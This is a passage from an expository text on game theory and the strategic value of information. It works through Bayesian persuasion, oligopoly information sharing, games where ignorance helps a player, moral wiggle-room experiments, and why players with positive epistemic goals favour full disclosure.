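If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 plays Middle in a and Left in b and pays nothing. If she reveals nothing, he plays Right, where gains and losses cancel out, and she also averages 0. Her best plan is to pick one row at the start and play it in every round, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. When player 2 sees Top, he assigns a probability of 3/4 to state a. He then expects to pay 3 per round if he plays Left, and 1 if he plays Middle or Right. Bottom is symmetrical, so she secures an average of 1 per round either way. Although the players' interests are completely opposed, player 1 wants player 2 to know more than he did at the start, but not everything.

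### How much a prosecutor wants a judge to know

Partial disclosure can also benefit the person disclosing when interests conflict only in some cases. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30 per cent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but by law he must report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

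Consider 100 such cases, with 30 guilty defendants and 70 innocent ones.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones, 60 people in total. Half of them are guilty, so the judge is just willing to convict. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. She convicts only if at least half of the people with the same evidence against them are guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants, no investigation can produce more than 60 convictions.

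The judge reasons correctly. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to obtain convictions, and she still has no better verdict than guilty in any of the 60 cases. Yet she gets only 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without an investigation. Because the prosecutor withholds information, she gets 30 fewer verdicts right than she would with full disclosure, and he gains 30 convictions, all of innocent people.

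The prosecutor needs the judge to assign guilt a probability of at least 50 per cent, so her ignorance alone is not enough. To convict, she must consider guilt possible, which is a condition of the form K̂. But she also considers guilt possible when there is no investigation, and then she acquits. The observation game does not capture this difference, because a judge at 30 per cent and a judge at 50 per cent both count as ignorant.

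The mathematics is the same as in the repeated game. The prosecutor's chance of a conviction is 0 if the judge thinks the probability of guilt is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. An investigation can lead her to various probabilities, but their average must be the initial 0.3. His best overall chance of a conviction is therefore the value at 0.3 of the smallest concave function that is never below his payoff. This function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between probabilities 0 and 1/2, so at 0.3 it equals 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain the connection with Aumann and Maschler by noting that a player's first moves don't affect her long-run average payoff, so she can use them purely as signals.

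They also show that the sender does best to disclose nothing if the sender's payoff is concave (curving downward) in the receiver's beliefs, and everything if it is convex (curving upward). The receiver's initial belief matters too. If 60 per cent of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict everybody without an investigation, so the prosecutor would want her to learn nothing.

These results assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the outcome once he has it. If he could conceal it, the judge would have to consider what his silence meant.

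### Whether competing firms want informed rivals

Firms in the same market also have mixed interests, since they compete for customers but all benefit from high prices. Economists have asked whether a firm should share what it knows about the market with its rivals. In most of their models, each firm decides whether to share its information before it receives any, and the firms then compete. The answer depends on whether the firms compete by setting quantities (Cournot competition) or prices (Bertrand competition), and on whether the information concerns the demand that all firms face or one firm's own costs.

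A small example with two firms shows the pattern. Only firm 1 receives private information, which it can share with firm 2 or keep. When the firms set quantities, the market price is A minus the total quantity. When they set prices, each firm sells A plus its rival's price minus twice its own price. In the demand cases, A is 90 or 150 with equal probability, and production is free. In the cost cases, A is always 120, firm 2 has a unit cost of 30, and firm 1 has a unit cost of 0 or 60 with equal probability.

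| Firms set | Firm 1 learns about | Firm 1's average profit if firm 2 is ignorant | Firm 1's average profit if firm 2 is informed | Firm 1 prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Demand | 1,825 | 1,700 | Conceal |
| Prices | Demand | 3,312.5 | 3,400 | Share |
| Quantities | Its own cost | 1,125 | 1,300 | Share |
| Prices | Its own cost | 2,250 | 2,192 | Conceal |

When two firms choose quantities and only firm 1 knows whether demand is weak or strong, firm 2 produces 40 units either way. Firm 1 produces 25 units and earns 625 if demand is weak, and produces 55 and earns 3,025 if it is strong. If both firms know the demand, each produces 30 units when it is weak and 50 when it is strong, and firm 1 earns 900 or 2,500. Sharing the information therefore raises firm 1's profit by 275 when demand is weak, because firm 2 cuts its output. It lowers firm 1's profit by 525 when demand is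 strong, because firm 2 expands when each sale is worth most.

In the other three cases, too, an informed rival helps firm 1 in one state and harms it in the other, and the state in which firm 1 has more at stake decides the matter:

- With prices and demand, an informed rival charges more when demand is strong. This sends customers to firm 1 when it can charge them a high price.
- With quantities and costs, an informed rival produces less when firm 1's cost is low. This leaves firm 1 more of the market when it earns most on each unit.
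- With prices and costs, an informed rival lowers its price from 60 to 56 when firm 1's cost is low, and so takes away customers on whom firm 1 would have earned a lot. It raises its price to 64 when firm 1's cost is high, but the extra customers are then worth little to firm 1.

More general models give the same signs. In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Gal-Or (1985) models firms that set quantities and choose how much of their information about demand to reveal. Sharing none is the unique Nash equilibrium. In *Duopoly information equilibrium* (2009, first published in 1984), Vives models two firms that are uncertain about demand. If they sell substitutes, such as rival brands of coffee, sharing is a dominant strategy when they set prices, and concealing is dominant when they set quantities. If they sell complements, such as printers and ink, the result is reversed.

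Raith (1996) brought almost all of the earlier models into a single framework. Currarini and Feri survey this work in *Information sharing in oligopoly* and use two effects that Raith identified to explain when disclosure helps or harms the discloser. First, a rival may learn about its own profits, as it does when firms share information about demand. This helps the discloser if the firms' strategies are strategic complements, meaning that each firm responds to an increase by the other with an increase of its own, as firms usually do when they set prices. It harms the discloser if the strategies are strategic substitutes, as they usually are when firms set quantities. Second, a rival may learn about the discloser's profits, which Currarini and Feri say always helps the discloser.

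"Always" is too strong if firms set prices and the information concerns costs. Currarini and Feri use a profit formula in which a firm's uncertain cost is multiplied only by the firm's own choice. Under price competition, that cost is also multiplied by the rival's price, because a higher rival price brings in customers whom the firm must supply at that cost. This extra term is why firm 1 prefers to conceal its cost in the last row of the table.

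Raith considered this case and argued that the results for two firms do not extend to larger markets. Hornig and Stadler, in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, trace this claim to an error in his analysis that Jin had also pointed out in 2000. They prove that when firms sell substitutes and compete on price, concealing costs is a dominant strategy for any number of firms. *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* extends this result to complements. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) explain that when a rival can predict a firm's price, the two prices become more closely correlated, which harms the firms under cost uncertainty.

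Hornig and Stadler add that their model explains why firms generally refuse to reveal their costs, but they present no data on how often firms refuse. Jansen and Pollak (2014) provide some experimental evidence on demand information. They studied pairs of firms that may or may not receive such information. In theory, firms that receive it should disclose it selectively to influence their competitor, and participants in the laboratory experiment often did.

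Even if each firm does best by concealing its information, all of them may prefer an agreement for everyone to share. For firms that set quantities and face uncertain demand, Currarini and Feri report that such an agreement is profitable if ε/δ < 2/(n + 1). Here n is the number of firms, δ measures how strongly a firm's own output lowers its price, and ε measures how strongly a rival's output does. The limit is 2/3 for two firms and 1/3 for five, so the products must be fairly different. Each firm would still like to receive the others' information and conceal its own, as the buyer and the seller would in the house sale. But these firms can all gain from a binding exchange, unlike the buyer and seller in the coin version, who both lose if both reveal.

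### When each player wants the other informed

If we change one feature of the Aumann–Maschler game, the informed player wants the other player to know the truth rather than stay ignorant. Suppose a third party pays each player one unit in the cases where player 2 used to pay player 1. The players now have the same interests, like two friends who want to meet at one of two cafés, only one of which is open today.

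| Who knows the state | Player 1's result with opposed interests | Player 1's best result with shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Only player 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

If nobody knows the state, the players can settle on Top and Left, which wins half the time. If only player 1 knows it, the players still can't win more than half the time, because player 2 must make the same choice in both states, and that choice is right in only one. The same holds if only player 2 knows. If both know, they can win every time.

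When player 1 knows the state, player 2's knowledge lowers her payoff by 1/2 if their interests are opposed and raises it by 1/2 if they are shared. With shared interests, her own knowledge gains her nothing unless he also knows the state, so she should show him the coin if it is hers. Player 2 would do the same if the coin were his. Each therefore wants both players to know the state, which is a positive goal.

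The last column of the table assumes that the players coordinate well, but they may not. Even if both know that the state is a, Bottom and Right form a Nash equilibrium in which both get 0, because neither can win by switching alone. A team that plans its strategies together avoids this problem and can ignore what it learns, so more information cannot hurt it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) shows that this holds even when the team plays against another team.

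If the two friends play repeatedly in the same state, player 1 does not have to show her coin. She can play Top in a and Bottom in b, and player 2 learns the state from her first choice. Both can then win every later round. If their interests were opposed, she would win nothing from the second round on after making the same move.

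## When an agent gains from its own ignorance

An agent with a self-positive goal never wants to be ignorant herself. In a zero-sum game she has no reason to, because extra information cannot hurt her. In other games, however, learning something can leave a player worse off.

### A guessing game

Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and player 2 hears her guess before making his own. If both name the same colour, each gets 2, even if they are wrong. If they name different colours, the player who is right gets 6 and the other gets 0. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, credit this game to Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir.

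If neither player has seen the card, player 2 can copy player 1's guess and get 2 for certain, or contradict it and have a 50% chance of getting 6, which averages 3. He therefore contradicts her, and each player's expected payoff is 3.

Now suppose player 1 has seen the card and player 2 knows this. If she names the true colour, he would get 0 by contradicting her, so he copies her and both get 2. She cannot do better by lying, because she still gets 2 if he copies the lie and gets 0 if he contradicts it.

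If only player 2 has seen the card, he copies player 1 when she is right, and each gets 2. When she is wrong, he contradicts her and gets 6, while she gets 0. The table gives the average payoffs when both players know who has seen the card.

| Who has seen the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Only player 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only player 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

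Player 1 loses 1 by looking at the card if player 2 hasn't seen it, but gains 1 if he has.

Her loss comes from what player 2 knows about her. Suppose she peeks at the card while he still believes that nobody has seen it. He contradicts her guess as before, but now she always names the true colour and gets 6. We can separate the effect of her knowledge from the effect of his belief about it by letting him be mistaken in either direction. These are player 1's average results when player 2 has not seen the card:

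| | Player 2 thinks she has not seen the card | Player 2 thinks she has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| **She has not seen it** | 3 | 2 |
| **She has seen it** | 6 | 2 |

Whatever he believes about what she knows, she does at least as well with the knowledge as without it. But she does worse if he thinks she has it, whether or not he's right.

It does not hurt her if player 2 slightly suspects that she has peeked. If he thinks she has peeked with probability r, he expects her guess to be wrong with probability (1 − r)/2, so he expects a payoff of 3(1 − r) from contradicting her. If r is below 1/3, this is more than the 2 he gets by copying her.

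But if she could peek freely without anyone noticing, peeking would never hurt her and might help. Player 2 should therefore assume she has peeked, in which case both get 2. To get 3, she has to let him see she hasn't peeked.

In an observation game, everyone notices who shows what to whom. If the card belonged to a third player, player 1 could learn its colour only openly, so she would get 3 if she stayed ignorant and 2 if she learned it, but never 6. With p for "the card is red", these payoffs would give her the goal ¬Kw₁p, which is not self-positive. She could not enforce this goal, because players in an observation game choose only what to reveal and cannot refuse information, for example by handing back an envelope unopened.

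Outside the observation game, people can often refuse information, which matters to anyone who supplies it. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study a "maven", an outsider who has information relevant to a game and can influence the outcome by passing it on. In the guessing game, a maven who announced the colour to both players would lower each player's payoff by 1. If he offered to tell only player 1, she would do best to refuse where player 2 could see. In work on information design, Taneva treats people's willingness to look at what they receive as a constraint on the designer. A designer who overlooks this constraint may get results far from those intended, even when trying to help the people involved.

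### Protection by ignorance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that complete information and a working line of communication are not always an advantage to someone who faces a threat. A threat can influence only a person who learns of it, so someone who knows that his threat will not reach its target has nothing to gain from making it.

Let p stand for "player 2 has committed himself to punishing a refusal". Player 1 is safe if K₂¬K₁p, that is, if player 2 knows that she does not know of his commitment. The commitment could not influence her and would only oblige him to carry out the punishment, so he does better not to make it. Her ignorance alone, ¬K₁p, would not protect her, because if he wrongly believed that she had heard the threat, he might commit himself and then punish her refusal as defiance. The self-positive class excludes K₂¬K₁p as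 a goal for player 1.

Schelling also imagines two parachutists who have landed some distance apart and want to meet, though each would prefer the other to walk. One of them announces her position by radio, adds that her transmitter works but her receiver does not, and says she will wait there. The other has to walk, because she cannot hear any counterproposal. This works only if he believes her receiver is broken.

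In another of his cases, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, but neither of them can find a way to guarantee her silence. She has less need to give such a guarantee if she has never seen the kidnapper's face and he knows that she hasn't.

Schelling compares such cases to burning one's bridges to convince an enemy that one cannot retreat. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) makes this comparison exact by proving that giving up information is formally equivalent to giving up options. A player with more information has more strategies, because she can make her action depend on what she knows. Conversely, whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, we can represent the difference as those players knowing more in the first game.

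Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people recognise the advantage of visible ignorance. In their experiment, two players divide 100 points. Player A demands a number of points, and then player B does. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Before A makes a demand, B decides whether to see it.

If A knows that B will look, A can demand 99 and leave B to choose between 1 point and none. If A knows that B will not look, A cannot exploit moving first, and an even split is the obvious solution, though any division of the 100 points is then a Nash equilibrium. But if A does not find out what B has decided, B should look, because A's demand cannot depend on B's decision and B can adjust to it.

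Participants in Copenhagen played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners. In one treatment, A saw B's decision before making a demand, and in another, A did not.

| | B players who chose not to look | B's average points without looking | B's average points after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees B's decision | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| A does not see it | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |

The B players did not understand this immediately. When A could see their decision, fewer than 40 per cent avoided looking at first, but more than 85 per cent did so towards the end. They learned this partly from experience, as players who had earned more without looking became more likely to avoid looking again. In the other treatment, most made the right choice from the start. People may find it easier to see why information is useful than why it is harmful.

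B also lost less by looking than it would have against a purely self-interested A, because A demanded an average of 63.3 points when it knew that B would look, far fewer than the 99 a purely self-interested A would demand. B players often responded to a large demand by asking for too much, which left both players with nothing. These failures explain why B's ignorance did not hurt A, who earned 46.1 points when B visibly refused to look and 45.9 when B looked.

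A player can also give up information to encourage cooperation. Suppose a woman and a man will play one of two games. She does best by cooperating in one and by exploiting him in the other, but cooperating is better for her on average. If she knows which game they are playing, he has to protect himself. If he knows that she doesn't know, he can expect her to cooperate and can safely cooperate too. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed pairs of participants two games and let each participant choose, at no cost, whether to learn which one they would play. Before play began, each was told what the other had chosen. Participants recognised that giving up the information could make the other player more cooperative, and their choices fitted the predictions for rational players.

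### Information that destroys insurance

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can make everyone worse off by removing their opportunity to insure each other. The lecture slides *Chapter 2 Information* (2014) give the simple example of two workers, Smith and Jones, who both dislike risk. At the end of the year their employer will dismiss one of them at random and promote the other. The dismissed worker will end up with 0 and the promoted one with 100.

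The workers can agree now that whoever gets the promotion will give half the money to the other, so each ends up with 50. Suppose a worker's satisfaction is the square root of his wealth. Without the agreement, his satisfaction is equally likely to be √0 = 0 or √100 = 10, an average of 5. He would be equally satisfied with 25 for certain, since √25 = 5. The agreement gives him 50 for certain, so it is worth 25 more to him than the gamble.

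If the employer announces the decision before they sign, the worker who will get the promotion no longer has a reason to share. Both workers would have preferred the employer to keep quiet, because the announcement replaces a certain 50 for each of them with a gamble worth 25. Neither can use the information to change who loses his job or to increase the total of 100.

The announcement does no harm if it comes after the workers have signed a binding agreement, so they want to stay ignorant only until then. An observation game cannot represent such a goal directly, because it has one round of disclosures and evaluates every goal after that round.

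Private information can destroy the agreement as well. Suppose only Smith has learned what the employer will do, and Jones knows that he has. Smith will sign only if he is the one who will lose his job. Jones can work this out and refuses, so both are left with the gamble. The slides also mention that ignorance can help a player because others may be more willing to trade with her if they need not fear that she knows more than they do.

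If Jones does not suspect that Smith knows anything, Smith can sign when he is about to lose his job and decline when he is about to be promoted. He ends up with 50 or 100, which is worth about as much to him as a guaranteed 73. Like player 1 in the guessing game, Smith does best when his knowledge is secret, less well when both workers are ignorant, and worst when Jones knows that he knows.

### When information does no harm

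A person who decides alone can't lose by receiving free information, since she can ignore it and nobody else reacts to her having it. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) traces this result to Frank Ramsey and David Blackwell. It shows that the result doesn't always hold for someone who can gather free information before receiving a message from another player, even if she has only two possible actions.

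This kind of game is not unusual. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) studies small changes in what players know and proves that information can have negative value in practically every game unless one restricts how the game may change. Guaranteeing that information is harmless therefore requires limiting either what others learn about a player's information or how far the players' interests differ.

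Neyman (1991) takes the first approach in *The Positive Value of Information*. He objects to the usual comparison between a game in which a player is informed and one in which she is not. In the guessing game, player 1's average falls from 3 to 2 when she looks, but player 2 also learns that she has looked. To change only player 1's information, Neyman places both situations inside one larger game.

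Suppose that in our example chance decides whether player 1 sees the card, and player 2 knows the probability r but not the outcome. If r is below 1/3, he contradicts her guess, and she gets 6 if she has seen the card and 3 on average if she has not. If r is above 1/3, he copies her, and she gets 2 either way. Seeing the card never leaves her worse off. Neyman proves that, in general, a player cannot lose in equilibrium when her information alone improves in this way.

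Player 1 can still benefit from ignorance that her opponent knows about. She would prefer a game in which r is 0 and both players know it to one in which r is 1. The theorem applies to people who learn something without their opponents noticing, whereas Schelling's cases concern people whose opponents know what they could have learned.

The standard theory of games with incomplete information assumes that the kind of information each player receives is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu finds that if one relaxes this assumption, players again have no reason to assign a negative value to free information.

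The other approach lets everyone know who has learned what but restricts the payoffs. In *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) consider games in which one combination of payoffs is best for every player once the players have the better information. They prove that no equilibrium with less information can give any player more than this combination does.

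The two friends who want to meet at the only open café satisfy this condition, since winning every time is the best result for both. The guessing game does not satisfy it, because one player can get 6 only if the other gets 0. Any game in which the players divide a fixed sum, as Poulsen and Roos's participants did, also fails to satisfy it.

*Positive value of information in games* proves that, under this condition, the best result is one of the better-informed players' Nash equilibria, but there may be others, so the two friends could still settle on the wrong café. The paper also contains a converse. If no possible combination of payoffs is best for everyone, there is a game with those possible payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Information is not harmful in every such game, though, since many zero-sum games also lack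 a combination that is best for both players.

The assumption behind self-positive goals is therefore reasonable when interests are completely opposed or when one result is best for everyone. It is less reliable in bargaining, insurance and other situations where people can gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms.

### Ignorance as an excuse

People also avoid information when no other player could react to their having it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed this in a 2007 experiment on what they called moral wiggle room. One participant, the dictator, chose between options A and B, while the other, the recipient, had no choice.

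In the baseline treatment, option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5. 74 per cent of dictators chose B.

In the hidden-payoff treatment, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid her $5, but she did not know what the recipient would get. His payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the baseline or reversed, in which case A paid him $5 and B paid him $1. She could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 per cent of dictators did not click. Among all dictators whose hidden payoffs matched the baseline, only 38 per cent chose B.

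| Recipient's hidden payoffs | A pays dictator, recipient | B pays dictator, recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Same as baseline | $6, $1 | $5, $5 |
| Reversed | $6, $5 | $5, $1 |

Some dictators must have been willing to choose B if they knew the payoffs but unwilling to click to find them out. Indifference to the recipient cannot explain why the share choosing B fell from 74 to 38 per cent, because dictators who did not care would have chosen A in the baseline as well.

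Concern for the recipient cannot explain this combination either. Suppose a dictator values each dollar for the recipient as much as w dollars for herself. When the payoffs match the baseline, she prefers B if 5 + 5w > 6 + w, or w > 1/4. If she doesn't look, her best choice is A, worth 6 + 3w on average. If she looks, she can choose B when the payoffs match the baseline and A when they are reversed, which is worth 5.5 + 5w on average. Looking is therefore also better when w > 1/4, so anyone who cares enough to choose B when informed should want to look.

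Her behaviour makes more sense if knowledge can make her worse off. Suppose she cares only about her own money and her opinion of herself, and would feel $2 worse after knowingly choosing A at the recipient's expense. If she looks, she chooses B for $5 when A would hurt the recipient and A for $6 when it would not, an average of $5.50. If she does not look, she can choose A and keep $6 without the bad feeling, so she gains an average of 50 cents by staying ignorant.

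*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of experiments with variations of this design, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 treatment effects. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it. This is less than half the 36-point fall in the original experiment, but it is based on far more data.

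Vu and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with people seeking excuses for selfishness while maintaining a positive self-image. They do not claim that self-image explains all of the avoidance. Some participants may not have cared about the effects on others, and some may have wanted to look good to other people. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes a remark that both social pressure and the desire to see themselves in a good light lead people to behave altruistically. All participants were studied either online, for instance through Amazon Mechanical Turk, or in Western European or American laboratories, so the 40 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere.

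If people avoid information to protect their self-image, the way a choice is presented should also matter. Vu suggests that moralistic language threatens their self-image and so encourages them to look away. Less moralistic language might make them more willing to look at the information, but she notes that researchers still need to test this more systematically.

These experiments provide no evidence that people use ignorance strategically. The recipient cannot reward the dictator for being uninformed or punish her for being informed, so she gains nothing if he knows she has not looked. We therefore cannot use the 40 per cent figure to estimate how many people would refuse information to influence an opponent. The experiments by Poulsen and Roos and by Kandel and colleagues are better evidence for that.

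The dictator's motive is also harder to reconcile with self-positive goals. Player 1 in the guessing game would prefer secret knowledge to ignorance, and she settles for ignorance only because player 2 would find out. Secrecy wouldn't help a dictator who wants to protect her opinion of herself, because she would still know what she had learned.

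## Why purely positive goals favour telling everything

The players in the last two sections gained from ignorance, either another person's or their own. A player with a positive goal cannot gain this way, so she never loses by telling everything she knows. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch prove this for public announcement games, and van Ditmarsch and Simon prove it for observation games.

### Truths that more information cannot spoil

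Suppose both coins show heads and player 1 says aloud, "My coin shows heads." This rules out TH and TT for both players and leaves HH and HT. A truthful announcement removes the situations in which it would be false, so it never removes the actual one. It also adds no situations and changes no facts.

If a positive formula is true in a situation that survives the announcement, it is still true there afterwards. We can prove this rule by rule, as we did for self-positive goals. Facts, "and" and "or" work as before, which leaves Kᵢα. If Kᵢα was true before the announcement, α was true in every situation that player i could not rule out. The announcement can only remove some of these situations, and α is still true in the rest because the same proof applies to α, which is a simpler positive formula. So Kᵢα is still true. Since α can be any positive formula, the proof also covers nested knowledge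 such as K₁K₂p₁.

The proof fails for K̂, which needs only one suitable situation, because the announcement may remove that one. In HH, K̂₂¬p₁ is true only because player 2 cannot rule out TH. Once player 1 announces heads, player 2 can rule out TH, so the formula becomes false.

Announcing some truths makes them false. If player 1 says, "My coin shows heads and you do not know it", her statement is true until player 2 hears it. Logicians call this statement, written p₁ ∧ ¬K₂p₁, a Moore sentence, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this type of sentence as the typical example of a truth that becomes false when announced. Positive formulas always stay true after they are announced.

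The step for K also works in an observation game, where showing a coin removes no situations, because it requires only that players can still rule out whatever they could before. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use refinements to describe both kinds of disclosure. One model refines another if the facts match and every situation a player considers possible in the new model corresponds to one she considered possible in the old model. The reverse need not hold, so players may have ruled out more. Any positive formula that is true in the old model is also true in the new one.

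Once achieved, a positive goal stays achieved no matter what anyone learns. A self-positive goal is guaranteed to stay achieved only when its owner is the one learning. Both guarantees require that messages are true and the facts don't change. If player 1 could turn her coin over after showing it, player 2 would no longer know which side was up.

The grammar printed in Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch contains one more rule, which allows some formulas that require ignorance. For any positive α and β, it allows [α]β, "if α is true, β is true after its announcement". If α is K₂p₁ and β is the contradiction p₁ ∧ ¬p₁, the formula is true exactly when nobody can truthfully announce that player 2 knows p₁, which means that he does not know it. Player 1 could make it false by announcing heads. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the rule as [¬α]β, and formulas of this kind do stay true after further announcements.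 The missing negation does not affect goals that are only about facts and knowledge.

### The most a player can say

In an observation game, "telling everything" means showing every variable to every player. The meaning is less obvious when players can announce any formula they know to be true. Suppose player 1 has two coins and both show heads. Her coins could have landed in four ways, and she can truthfully narrow these down to any set that includes the actual one. This gives her 2³ = 8 different announcements, including saying nothing of substance, "at least one shows heads", "they match" and "both show heads".

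"Both show heads" rules out everything that any of the other seven would rule out. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch call an announcement a maximal informative announcement if it rules out every situation that any other announcement the player could truthfully make would rule out. They prove that in a finite model each player has exactly one in each situation, ignoring differences of wording. To construct it, the player denies every situation she can rule out, which leaves the others with exactly the situations she cannot tell apart from the actual one. If the others were unsure what she knows, they also learn what she does not know.

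For a player with a positive goal, the maximal informative announcement is weakly dominant. The proof combines its definition with the survival of positive formulas:

1. Fix what the other players announce, and suppose player 1 reaches her goal with some announcement of her own.
2. Replace that announcement with her maximal one. Every situation that now remains also remained before.
3. The actual situation is still among them, so her positive goal is still true.

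Player 1 therefore wins with the maximal announcement whenever she would have won with some other announcement. This requires only that her goal be positive. The other players may want anything, including for her to stay ignorant.

Telling everything can be weakly dominant without helping player 1. If her goal is just Kw₁p₂, nothing she says about her own coin affects it, so hiding is weakly dominant too. Disclosure makes a difference only if her goal requires another player to know something she can tell them, as Kw₂p₁ does.

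A player may have a dominant strategy without knowing which one it is. An example is the player discussed earlier, who wants her opponent to know how her coin landed if and only if his own coin shows heads. Revealing her coin is dominant if his shows heads, and hiding it is dominant otherwise. She knows one of the two is dominant but cannot tell which.

This cannot happen to a player with a positive goal. Her maximal announcement depends only on what she knows, so it is the same in all situations she cannot tell apart. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch conclude that she always knows what to do. They also score whole plans by their average result over all situations. The player with two coins has 8 possible announcements in each of four cases, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 plans. If her goal is positive, she doesn't need to compare them, because always naming both coins is weakly dominant.

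### When every goal is positive

If all players have positive goals, each has a weakly dominant announcement, and together these announcements form a Nash equilibrium in every situation.

This equilibrium is also at least as good for every player as any other combination of announcements. Full disclosure by everybody rules out every situation that any other combination rules out, so if a player's positive goal is true under another combination, it is also true under full disclosure. Even when players have different positive goals, none of them has to lose for another to win.

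In an observation game, we can check whether a positive goal can be reached by deleting every K from it and seeing whether what remains is true. This works because after full disclosure everybody knows every fact, so Kᵢα is true whenever α is. Kw₁p₂ becomes p₂ ∨ ¬p₂, so player 1 can always reach it. K₁p₂ becomes p₂, so she can reach it only if player 2's coin shows heads.

Van Ditmarsch and Simon prove the counterpart of the equilibrium result for observation games, in which each player plans without knowing how the other players' coins landed. Two plans may then each do better in a different situation, and a player needs a rule for comparing them. Van Ditmarsch and Simon consider four:

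- A pessimist compares the worst results that the plans could have in the situations she cannot tell apart.
- An optimist compares the best results.
- A realist counts the situations in which she wins.
- Under the "maximal" rule, a player has a reason to switch if the new plan does better in even one of these situations.

If all goals are positive, no other plan does better than full disclosure in any situation. Everyone revealing everything is therefore an equilibrium under all four rules.

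### How both players can lose by hiding

Full disclosure is not always the only equilibrium. Suppose both players have the goal Kw₁p₂ ∧ Kw₂p₁, so each wants both players to know both coins.

| | Player 2 hides | Player 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hides** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 reveals** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Revealing is weakly dominant for player 1. If player 2 hides his coin, she gets 0 either way, and if he reveals it, she gets 1 by revealing and 0 by hiding. The same is true for player 2, so it is an equilibrium for both to reveal, and both then win.

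If both hide, both lose, and this is also an equilibrium. Player 1 cannot gain by showing her coin, because she still would not know his, and player 2 is in the same position. The two cases where only one player reveals are not equilibria, because the other player could reveal too and win.

Revealing weakly dominates hiding in this game, with a tie exactly when the other player hides. If both players hide, neither can gain by switching, so hiding can be part of an equilibrium. Strict dominance would rule this out, because a player who hid could always gain by revealing instead.

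*Boolean Observation Games* has a similar case, the story of Tony and Maria, although their shared goal as a whole is not positive. If they love each other, the goal is that both know it. In that case, they win if both declare their love and lose if both keep quiet, and both outcomes are equilibria.

The number of bad equilibria grows with the number of players. Suppose three players have one coin each and share the goal that everybody know every coin. Each can show her coin to both of the others, to either one or to neither, which makes 4³ = 64 combinations. In one, everybody discloses everything and wins. In nine, exactly one player holds something back, and she can win by disclosing it. The other 54 are equilibria in which everyone loses, because at least two players hold something back and nobody can reach the goal by switching alone.

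A pessimist can also stick with a plan that reveals only some of what she knows. Suppose the two players each plan to show their coin only if it shows heads, so that they win in HH and lose otherwise. If a player whose coin shows tails showed it anyway, she would win when the other coin shows heads but still lose when it shows tails, because it would stay hidden. Her worst case would be no better, so the pessimist's rule gives her no reason to switch, although each of the other three rules does.

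However, the equilibrium in which both always hide is fragile. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will reveal with probability ε, she expects ε from revealing and 0 from hiding, so she does better by revealing unless she is certain that he will hide. If revealing carried a penalty c, as it often does in practice, she would need ε to be greater than c, and mutual silence would be harder to escape. Observation games have no such penalty, so revealing is never worse than hiding and is sometimes strictly better. Players who choose weakly dominant strategies of this kind will both reveal, without having to agree in advance or predict what the other will do.

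### No single announcement fits every situation

Suppose the same two players make public announcements instead of showing their coins. In HH, both announcing "heads" is an equilibrium. In TT, neither can announce "heads", because it would be false. We might look for a single pair of announcements, one per player, that is an equilibrium in all four situations.

Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch prove that such a combination can only consist of uninformative announcements. A player may announce only what she knows. If she can make the same announcement in every situation, she knows it in every situation, so it is true in all of them and rules none of them out. The argument depends on only one property of equilibria, that the players must be able to make the announcements, so it also holds for any other solution concept.

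In the sharing game, the only combination of this kind is the equilibrium in which both players say nothing of substance and both lose. With other positive goals, there may be no such combination. If player 1's goal is Kw₂p₁, saying nothing is not an equilibrium, because she can win by announcing how her coin landed.

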